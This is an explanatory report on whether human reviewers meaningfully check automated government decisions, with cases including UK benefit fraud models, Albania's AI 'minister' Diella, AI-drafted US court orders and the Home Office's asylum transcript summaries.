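# Human oversight of automated government decisions: real review and rubber-stamping

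## Automated public decisions and the people who sign them

Governments make millions of decisions about individual people, on benefits, visas, bail and public contracts, and for decades they have used software for parts of that work. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or produces a score, recommendation or draft that an official uses to make it. Laws and official guidance in many countries call for a human in the process. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such documents. The human may check the software's output and sometimes overrule it, or may sign whatever appears on the screen. The person affected by the decision usually can't tell whether anyone checked it.

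### One claim, from the data to the letter

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs it, has published enough about how it checks claims for readers to follow the process and see where a person could step in. This section describes two of the programmes it uses, one that matches bank data and one that scores requests for early payment. A new claimant would normally encounter the scoring first, but the matching is simpler, so it is described first.

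Data matching means comparing what a claimant has told the agency with records that somebody else holds. DWP's newest version uses bank records. According to DWP's *Code of practice on eligibility verification notices* (2026), the Secretary of State can issue a notice requiring a bank to look for accounts that meet certain "eligibility indicators", such as savings above the benefit's limit. The bank sends back the account number, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account meets the indicator. It must not send transactions. In a written answer on 2 November 2026, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits: Bank Services* (2026), DWP confirmed that it had issued the first notice and that it expects "near full coverage" of the people on Universal Credit and two other benefits.

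People can first intervene when they choose the indicators, but that choice applies to everyone at once, before any official has looked at anybody's circumstances. An account can hold somebody else's money, and a match won't show this. DWP promises in its factsheet on the measure that a human will always take part in any later decision affecting an award. Two campaigning groups, Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE, wanted the statute to require human involvement. Their *BBW and JUSTICE Briefing PAFER Consideration of Lords Amendments* (2025) describes an amendment requiring a human to take part in any decision to change a benefit or open an intrusive investigation. According to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), after a match the case goes into DWP's ordinary processes, which include suspending payment.

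DWP uses the score when a new claimant can't wait for the first payment and asks for an advance. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, software trained on the outcomes of earlier requests uses data from the claim to compute the probability that a request is fraudulent. Choosing the threshold for that probability is the second human intervention, and it again affects every claimant at once. If a request falls below the threshold and no other fraud control catches it, DWP typically pays on the same day without anyone reading the request.

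A request above the threshold goes to an official, who looks at the available information and approves or declines it. This official is the reviewer, the person (in other settings a judge) who may accept, change or reject the machine's output in a single case. DWP doesn't show the official a risk score or disclose that a model made the referral. It also adds to the queue a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so a request's presence there doesn't prove that the model rated it high-risk. How much this helps depends on the proportion of low-risk requests. If nineteen referrals in twenty were high-risk, an official would soon learn to treat a referral as a sign of risk.

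There is some evidence that these reviewers do examine the cases they are sent. In DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model was 2.8 times as likely to flag applicants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but officials refused flagged applicants in the older group only 0.58 times as often. If officials had refused every flagged request, that second ratio would have been 1. However, DWP counts a flag as correct when the official refuses payment, so the model would have looked nearly perfect if officials had simply followed its flags. The model also learns from the outcomes of past requests.

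Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, told Parliament that over three years officials had refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, saving less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Calculating the override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject, would also require the total number of flagged requests, but DWP withholds figures on the scale of the model's use.

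Claimants who are already receiving the benefit may face a full review. Under the government's guidance, *If your Universal Credit is reviewed*, an agent asks for identity documents and bank statements, then holds a phone appointment. Unlike the bank match and the score, the call gives the claimant a chance to explain. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review, and raised significant questions about whether the process can stay fair as it expands to millions.

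In November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model to choose which claims to review, with staff still making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals officials had upheld. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no numbers but said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the advances model only because that model sends requests to an official for review rather than to an investigator.

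The claimant then gets a letter, or more often a message in their online account. Its quality largely determines what lawyers call contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, understand it, dispute it and have it corrected. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) found Universal Credit notices that gave inadequate reasons and misreported the right of appeal. For most benefits, the claimant should ask within a month for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which an official reviews the decision. The official looks at the whole claim, so someone disputing the amount can end up with less, as Citizens Advice's *Challenging a benefit decision* warns. Keeping the reviewer unaware of the model has a drawback here too, because an official who doesn't know that software picked the case can't tell the claimant.

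### What kind of decision, and what kind of machine

A solely automated decision has no meaningful human involvement, and data protection law restricts such decisions or requires safeguards for them. In an augmented decision, an official formally decides after receiving a machine's score, recommendation or draft. One system can produce both kinds. When an official refuses a flagged request for an advance, the refusal is augmented. In its record, DWP says there is "no automated decision making by the model" but also mentions requests that are "approved automatically", and those approvals look solely automated on any ordinary reading. Few claimants will complain about a quick approval, but the human safeguard covers only the cases the system flags for review, and whoever sets the threshold decides how many those are.

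The software comes in roughly three kinds, and they give a reviewer different things to check. Fixed rules are instructions that people wrote in advance, for example that savings above a certain sum end entitlement. A reviewer who has the rule and the figures can redo the calculation. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The advances model works this way, and so does the tool in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, which predicts from the words of a claimant's message whether the person may be at risk of harm, so that staff can read the urgent messages first. The output is a probability or a ranking, usually without reasons that an official could test against the file. Language models produce text, such as a summary of the evidence or a draft of the decision. A draft includes reasons, but they may be fluent and wrong, or leave out the one document that mattered.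 The reviewer can only find this out by reading the original evidence, which the draft was supposed to make unnecessary.

Older automated systems warrant concern as well as newer ones. Engstrom (2024) points out in *The Automated State* that legal definitions aimed at sophisticated machine learning miss many troubling systems, since governments have used low-tech tools for decades and some of the worst failures came from crude ones.

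The human's role also varies. In the tightest arrangement, often called having a "human in the loop", a person approves each case before anything happens. In a looser one, the machine acts and a person watches for exceptions, stepping in when an alarm sounds or a claimant complains. In a still looser one, people set the goals and thresholds and look at the totals afterwards, but never see a case. DWP's advances combine all three. An official handles each flagged request, the random sample of low-risk requests provides a check on what the model misses, and managers decide when to retrain it. The statement "a human is always involved" could describe any of these arrangements.

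### Why reviewers stop looking

Rubber-stamping means approving the machine's output without an examination that could have changed the result. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who agrees with a good system 98 times in 100 may be doing the job properly. The detection rate, the share of the machine's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, is more informative. It is also harder to measure, because someone has to establish independently which outputs were wrong.

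One cause of rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to stop looking for problems, when other evidence should raise doubt. Green summarises how psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, such as refusing a flagged claimant whose bank statements support the claim. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, such as leaving a desperate message unread because the software didn't rank it as urgent. Reviewing flagged cases doesn't catch errors of omission, because unflagged cases never reach the reviewer.

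Even an alert official can rubber-stamp decisions if the job leaves no room for real review, most obviously because of caseload. According to CPAG, DWP's programme of Universal Credit reviews aimed for around 8 million reviews and planned to recruit 5,900 agents, which works out at about 1,350 reviews per agent over the life of the programme. Software can increase workloads as well as reduce them. Boughey (2026) notes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

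Targets also put pressure on officials to agree with a warning, even if nobody orders them to. The reviews were meant to prevent £6.4 billion of losses by 2027–28, and a review counts towards that target only if it ends in a lower award or none.

Missing information matters at least as much. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score of 0.87 has no basis for disagreeing. To overrule the machine, the reviewer needs the underlying records, some idea of what information the system lacks, and often a conversation with the claimant. All of this takes longer than accepting the output.

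Fear of blame can also push officials to follow a risk score when they can see it, as they can in many offices though not for DWP's advances. An official who approves a high-risk claim has to explain why the warning was wrong, and if the money goes to a fraudster, the file shows who approved it. An official who refuses an honest claimant will hear about it only if the claimant appeals. Following the score is therefore safer for the official even when it's the worse decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar point, arguing that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from above make reliance on the system "socially and cognitively rational". In his research, people given tools that supplied the answer relied on them more over time and then missed even obvious errors. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, writing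 about fraud detection in US federal agencies, treats over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable result of deciding under pressure rather than a personal failing. If they are right, telling officials to be more careful won't do much while the caseload and targets stay the same.

### Why agencies automate, and why officials had discretion

Agencies have decent reasons for wanting the software. DWP serves around 23 million people and spent £10.6 billion on delivering its services and running itself in 2025–26, and the government expects it to make efficiency savings while demand rises, the National Audit Office reports in *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026). Some of the promised savings deserve suspicion. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists a "supposed" £45 billion a year from digitisation as hype. The gains in speed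 are more credible. DWP once required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay an advance. Most requests now skip that step, and the median delay for a flagged request that an official approves is one day. The old human check was probably worse for an honest claimant with no money for food.

The other attraction of automation is consistency, since two officials can treat the same facts differently and some officials are prejudiced. Green, a critic of relying on human oversight, accepts that there is evidence that algorithms predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, but stresses that many systems in use have had high error rates and their own biases.

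The standard account of why officials have discretion comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose work Green draws on. Legislators leave discretion in place because policies have vague and conflicting aims, and because nobody can write a rule for every case. Lipsky's "street-level bureaucrats" are the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to particular people. They face what he calls an "essential paradox" because they must treat everyone alike by following rules fixed in advance, but must also respond to the person in front of them. Doing more of one means doing less of the other. A rule that payment stops after a missed phone appointment is predictable and treats everyone the same, including a claimant who was in hospital that day. A standard, such as stopping payment unless there was a good reason, lets the official ask why the claimant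 missed the appointment, but also lets the official arbitrarily believe one claimant and disbelieve another.

Officials need time to review automated decisions with judgement, but the agency bought the machine to save that time. This is the difficulty with using human oversight to combine the machine's consistency with an official's judgement in cases where the rule doesn't fit.

People disagree about whether the official in charge can effectively check an automated decision, and about where the check should lie if not. One view is that human review can work if agencies give reviewers the time, information and authority to disagree, and then test whether they catch mistakes. Green thinks the evidence shows that reviewers of single cases can't do the job, so he favours institutional oversight, in which bodies with the power to approve, audit or stop a system oversee it as a whole. Engstrom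 also looks beyond the reviewer, but expects more from courts adapting ordinary administrative law than from new regulation. Others would fully automate some decisions, because they think a nominal human reviewer adds delay and false comfort. Some would keep machines out of certain decisions, because they think a person is owed the judgement of another person.

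## AI ministers and AI in the courts in 2026

Albania has an AI "minister", the United Arab Emirates has announced an AI adviser for its cabinet, and news stories have reported that Estonia has a robot judge. On the public evidence, none of the three decides cases or awards contracts. But judges in several countries use AI in their ordinary work, which has already led to false statements in US court orders.

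### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, Albania's portal for public services. The prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his new cabinet on 11 September 2025. It would oversee all public procurement (the tenders through which the state buys goods, services and building work) and make the process "100% incorruptible", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Procurement in Albania has a poor record. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures of 30 former high officials prosecuted and 10 officials convicted in corruption cases.

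Diella isn't legally a minister. The constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, and the presidential decree approving the cabinet didn't list Diella, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The decree instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW dates the decree to 15 September and Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* dates it to 19 September, but they agree on what it did. Rama is politically answerable for Diella, but it's less clear who would be liable for a wrong output. A legal expert told DW that Albanian law doesn't define who is accountable for what an AI system does.

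The avatar gave a speech to parliament by video on 18 September 2025, and opposition members walked out. Five months later, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still technically a chatbot. An IT specialist told her there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, is suing for €1 million. She says she agreed to their use on the portal for a year and never to a ministerial role. The government says her claim has no basis.

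So for now there is no procurement output for an official to accept or refuse. The plans are much more ambitious.

### What the procurement system would do

An amendment to Albania's procurement law has allowed AI functions in tender procedures since 20 March 2024, well before Rama appointed Diella. European Movement Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026) records that, at a meeting in June 2026, an official of the Public Procurement Agency listed planned uses including estimating a contract's value, drafting technical specifications, evaluating bids, handling complaints and managing contracts. Brojka, who spoke at the same meeting, objected that the law doesn't specify the type of technology, the method or which institution is responsible for what.

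Some of this could reduce corruption without much machine judgement. Rama wants Diella to collect a company's documents directly from more than 40 public registries, so that officials can't tamper with them and businesses don't have to collect certificates from different offices. A reviewer could check such a document against the registry in a minute. Bid evaluations are harder to check, because it is partly a matter of judgement whether a low bid is realistic or a specification subtly favours one supplier. The official would need to read the bids to disagree with the software's ranking.

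The government and its observers have described the human role in at least three ways. According to *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a note by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, a procurement expert reviews Diella's recommendations at each stage before they become official. In a press conference transcript that the Albanian Government published in 2026, Rama says that Diella will review and evaluate offers "quickly, accurately, and impartially". Anyone with an objection could then have the whole process reviewed manually. On 10 November 2026, at a forum in Paris, he said that Albania was aiming for procurement done entirely with AI, according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. A week later, in Tirana, he said that humans would still make the decisions.

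These statements are consistent only if the human's role is very small. If AI does all the work and an official still formally awards the contract, the official only reviews and signs a finished ranking. The government hasn't publicly settled how many tenders each expert would handle, or whether the expert would see the bids or only the scores.

Manual review after an objection would be a much weaker safeguard than approval at each stage, because it would work only if a losing bidder could tell that something went wrong and was willing to complain.

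### The criminal inquiry

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and runs the portal it appears on. In December 2025 Albania's special court against corruption and organised crime placed the agency's director general and her deputy under house arrest, in an operation that covered eight people, the Tirana Times reported. Prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders.

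By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, accounts and cash, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The allegations include cash kickbacks hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors had charged the two officials and two owners of technology companies but not indicted anyone. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

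The inquiry has kept growing since then. In late August, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors regard as one of the group's leaders, and AKSHI's former director must report to prosecutors twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*. In November, the former head of the state intelligence service faced two further charges, for corruption and money laundering, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026). These are all still allegations.

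Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The case is directly relevant to Rama's promise of manual review. If that's true, the weak point in those tenders was the appeal, and software that ranks bids impartially wouldn't protect the next bidder who wants to object.

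AKSHI also led the working group that wrote the requirements for the new procurement system. The World Bank reviewed the 450-page document and raised no objection. That review is some reassurance about the requirements, but it doesn't establish who will later control the code, the training data and the weight given to price or experience. Rama has since announced a new state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, to work alongside AKSHI and recruit specialists at better pay.

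Kayser-Bril, who writes for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, thinks that AI could make corruption easier. Rigging a tender normally requires an official and a company to collude, which is risky for both. If nobody can audit the software that picks the winner, someone could alter the code or the training data to favour certain bidders and leave no trace. Brojka worries that bias could arise even if nobody commits a new crime. A model trained on past tenders, some of which went to favoured companies because of hidden corruption, may learn to prefer the same companies and make the result look legitimate. In both cases, an official who only checks whether the software followed its procedure would find nothing wrong.

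### The presentation of 17 November 2026 and the starting date

The headline of the public broadcaster's report, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026), credits the avatar with presenting the new procurement model. Much of the model is about people, however. It moves tenders from ministries to a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, which gets help from the UN's procurement agency. According to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that technology will support every link in the process while decision-making stays human. In the speech, he also said that Diella would supervise the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of offers, which is close to the reverse of a human supervising the machine.

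Reports differ on when the use of AI in procurement will begin. Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026) reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said on 7 October 2026 that she expected it to begin that autumn. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the target as "the coming autumn" in its headline and the autumn of the following year in its text.

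The best evidence is Rama's speech of 17 November, in which he said that the government was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. The system therefore didn't exist in mid-November, and it is very unlikely to be evaluating bids before the end of the year. He had said almost the same thing months earlier, when the World Bank had just cleared the requirements. A smaller AI tool could come into use sooner. For the full system, autumn 2027 is the earliest date that these statements support, and even that assumes the undated notice was written in 2026. The latest date Rama gives is 2030, when Albania hopes to join the EU.

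Rama's figures also suggest that Albania can improve procurement without AI. Contracts negotiated directly, without a prior notice or competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year, before Diella had evaluated any bids.

The government has promised that every step will be traceable and every decision auditable. In October 2025 DW found that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, and in August 2026 IntelliNews noted that it had yet to explain fully how Diella would oversee tenders. EU membership may not force it to disclose more. As Brojka reads the EU's AI Act, procurement software can fall outside the strict rules for high-risk systems if it only does preparatory work that a human later reviews. That would give a government a legal reason to call the reviewing official the decision-maker, even if the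 official does very little.

### The adviser in the Emirates' cabinet

The United Arab Emirates announced a more modest plan in June 2025, when its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The system would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government-owned companies. It would analyse proposed decisions and give technical advice.

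Ministers still decide, and they are free to ignore an adviser's output. The announcement gave a starting date, but that doesn't show that ministers have since relied on the system or that it has changed a decision. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, because cabinets deliberate in private. Someone refused a benefit can ask for the reasons, but isn't notified if an AI system recommended the policy behind the refusal.

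### American judges

Courts are a harder test of human oversight than cabinets, because a judge's signature on an order has immediate legal force. Researchers at Northwestern University asked 502 US federal judges about their use of AI and received 112 replies. About 60% of the respondents had used it in their work, and 22.4% used it weekly or daily. Only 1.8%, or about two judges, used it to draft documents that the court files.

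These numbers are uncertain because fewer than a quarter of the judges answered. If none of the others used AI, the true share in the sample would be about 13%, and if all of them did, about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may well have been more likely to answer, and judges who draft with it may have been less willing to say so. Chance also matters for the drafting figure. Even if the 112 respondents were perfectly representative, two positive answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

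Judges can also report only the AI use they know about, and two cases from July 2025 show that this is a serious limitation. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit after a lawyer for the company pointed out invented quotations and misreported outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. The original order named parties who weren't in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

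Both judges wrote to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about AI, to explain what had happened. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said the documents had gone out before the usual checks were complete.

A human was in charge in both cases, and the errors still reached the public record. The opposing lawyers who caught them had the full text, the skill to check the citations and a client who was paying them to look. These advantages made the errors unusually easy to contest, and few people who receive a benefits letter have any of them. Where neither side checks, an error may stand, and nobody knows how often that happens.

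Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites. These checks make it much easier to catch an invented case. They help less when a summary leaves out a party's best argument, because every citation in it may be accurate.

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County has been piloting Learned Hand, software that helps judges get through the parties' filings and prepare rulings. A specialised tool like this may well produce fewer fictitious cases than a general chatbot. The judge still makes the decision and can discard whatever the software produces, so these are augmented decisions. Filings are getting longer as litigants use AI to write them, and unless the court discloses it, someone reading a ruling can't tell whether the judge went back to the filings or relied on the software's draft.

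Judges can disclose how they use AI. In *Evans v HMRC*, a British tax case in 2025, Judge Christopher McNall stated in his published decision that he had used AI to summarise the documents and had checked the result, but had not used it for legal research. He was deciding a procedural dispute on paper, without a hearing, so it was a fairly safe case in which to try AI. The parties knew what the software had done and could have raised it on appeal.

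### China's warnings and Estonia's missing robot

Chinese courts use software after a judge has reached a proposed result. The software compares the result with earlier judgments in similar cases and flags a large departure. The purpose is consistency, since two people who committed the same theft in the same province shouldn't get very different sentences. An outlier may also be a sign of error or bribery.

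China's Supreme People's Court said in December 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, and that users may decline its help. Even so, in some courts the AI's warning to a judge also goes to the judge's superiors, and the *South China Morning Post* reported in 2022 that judges who rejected a recommendation had to explain themselves in writing. Requiring reasons is reasonable, since a good judge should be able to say why a case is unusual. But if only judges who depart from the pattern have to give them, they have the same incentive to agree as a benefits official who would have to explain ignoring a risk score.

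The parties normally see the judgment but not the warning, so they can't tell whether the judge changed the result because of it. China's courts have also published far fewer judgments since 2021, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what the software treats as normal.

Estonia does not have an AI judge. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the justice ministry wanted an AI system to decide small claims of up to €7,000. Other outlets repeated the story for years, often as if the system were already running. In 2022 the ministry published a correction saying that it had no project to develop an AI judge to replace human ones.

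Estonia has a largely electronic procedure for undisputed money claims. A creditor files the claim online, and the court sends the debtor a proposal to pay. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court can issue a payment order without a hearing. If the debtor objects, the fast procedure stops, and a creditor who wants to pursue the claim must take it to ordinary proceedings before a human judge.

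## The view that official review can be made real

After false statements appeared in one of his court orders, Judge Wingate kept human review but added a second clerk and printed copies of the cited cases to the procedure. People who think official review can work would likewise treat most rubber-stamping as a fault in how an agency arranges the work. Agencies decide how many cases a reviewer gets in a day, what the screen shows, what the targets reward and who takes the blame, so they can change these things. If a reviewer with two minutes and a score misses an error, that is weak evidence about what the same person would do with half an hour and the whole file. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite examples of people catching machines' mistakes, though they describe the research overall as mixed.

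### Four conditions, and how agencies defeat them

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define a reviewer as effective if and only if the reviewer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the outcome. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would put it right. Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Fitting intentions means, roughly, wanting to do the job properly.

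They argue that the first three conditions make someone morally responsible for a result. If they are right, an agency that gives its reviewers no power or no information can't fairly blame them for wrong decisions. The definition leaves open how much of each condition is enough, and it can't show that a review desk meeting all four would catch many errors. It is more useful for identifying what is wrong with a particular desk.

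An agency can remove a reviewer's causal power without changing the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no difference a "pseudo-option".

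Agencies can also let caseworkers overrule a tool but make it difficult to do so. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined a public register entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. The entry stresses that the caseworker has the final say, but one participant in the study pointed out that it couldn't show caseworkers' working conditions. They might be short of time, and might have to justify each departure from Avola's advice to quality assurance staff. The participant only suspected this of Avola, but any agency could easily create such conditions without meaning to.

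Losing causal power may damage the other conditions too, because a reviewer who can't change anything has little reason to study the file. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, people oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash.

The UK's asylum system shows how an agency can weaken officials' epistemic access while trying to help them. In 2024 the Home Office tested a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the summaries cut the time officials took to get through a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%. But the summaries didn't say where in the transcript each statement came from, so an official who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it. Specialists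 checked every summary before use and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, about six of the 26 users who answered the survey (23%) weren't fully confident in the summaries. Quality checks found no difference in the decisions, but the pilot was small.

The tool went into operation in April 2026. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding. Experts now rarely check the summaries themselves. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, found that experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that error rates were higher than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the ministry checked (22%)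 failed. However, the checkers may not have used the pilot's standard.

A bad summary does limited harm if officials read everything, but then they save less time. If they rely on the summary, they are judging an account of the interview that the claimant has never seen. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, the tool creates new text for the official to consider, when it could have indexed the original.

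Even a sober official can fail the self-control condition, because Sterz and colleagues also apply it to work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A reviewer who has just seen three hundred correct outputs is in that position, and better software makes the problem worse, because paying attention to something else becomes more reasonable. The EDPS restates the condition as "agency" and stresses that reviewers mustn't fear the consequences of overriding the system. Fear needs a different remedy from boredom, since the breaks and varied work that might help a tired reviewer won't help one who is afraid of a manager.

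Agencies usually undermine reviewers' fitting intentions through the targets they set. The EDPS notes that in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. It also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. All of this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, barely addresses intentions.

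### Tracking and tracing

A reviewer can meet all four conditions even when the process leaves out what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, therefore assess the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures. Writing mainly about weapons, they argue that a human who presses a button whenever a light comes on isn't in control, and they set two necessary conditions for control.

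The first is tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, reliably enough that different facts would have led to a different result. Their example of a system that gave right answers without tracking is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

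Matching bank records to benefit claims can fail in the same way. Suppose a claimant's account is over the savings limit because she is holding her late mother's money until the estate is settled. If her payments would stop no matter who owned the money, the process is tracking her balance and not her entitlement. An official can fix this by asking whose money it is, provided the official can act on the answer. The software doesn't have to recognise every good reason as long as somebody in the process can.

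It also matters whose reasons the process tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a distinction between proximal reasons, such as wanting to send a draft now, and distal reasons, which are broader and further from the action. A system can follow proximal reasons perfectly and still fail distal ones. For example, software may work very well for an official who wants to clear the queue by five o'clock, while people entitled to money lose it.

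The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which no one understands both. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same split could easily arise between a software supplier and a benefits manager.

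Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the responsible person needs suitable training and a practical way to act, so naming someone isn't enough. Albania's decree made Edi Rama responsible for the functioning of its virtual minister, but it didn't establish that he understands the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the biometric identity system Aadhaar failed both tests in Indian ration shops: it didn't track the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible when it turned someone away.

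Passing both tests wouldn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have meaningful control of a system and still use the system for bad ends, so an agency that wanted to discourage valid claims might pass both. Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons may not favour a single answer. Two careful officials could disagree, without either making a mistake, about whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

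### What the regulators ask for

The EDPS paper and *Human review*, part of a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), turn these ideas into instructions for agencies. Both make the employer responsible for providing good review. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions is a separate document.

The EDPS asks for "appropriate and sufficient" time and the ICO for a "manageable caseload". Neither gives a number, understandably, because confirming that a photo shows a driver takes less time than judging whether the driver broke the law. But without a number, an agency can call almost any caseload manageable. To follow this advice, an agency could time careful officials as they work through a sample of cases without the software, and use the results to set the caseload.

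Training should cover how the system works, what it can't do and how to respond when it fails. The EDPS wants reviewers to see real examples of wrong recommendations, because research has found that seeing the system fail during training can reduce automation bias. It also suggests telling reviewers which kind of error does more harm. Otherwise, a benefits reviewer who has heard only about fraud will concentrate on finding it.

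The ICO says that reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines set out in their job descriptions. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, authority means that reviewers can override a decision without hurting their careers when their performance is measured by throughput. This is probably the hardest demand to meet. An official who spends forty minutes correcting one case will look unproductive next to a colleague who confirmed ten, unless the agency stops measuring productivity by the number of cases completed.

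The ICO wants agencies to log each override with the reasons for it, which helps them find faults in the software. But Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who have to file a report after an override may let a wrong output stand. As in China's courts, the problem is that only people who disagree with the software have to give reasons. An agency can keep the log and remove most of this deterrent by requiring a sentence or two of reasons for every decision, including those that agree with the software.

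According to the EDPS, interface design matters because even the colours around a recommendation can encourage hasty acceptance. It recommends showing the system's confidence and the reasons for its recommendation, but explanations can also make decisions worse. It cites an experiment with 220 clinicians, who chose treatments less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple, easily understood explanations.

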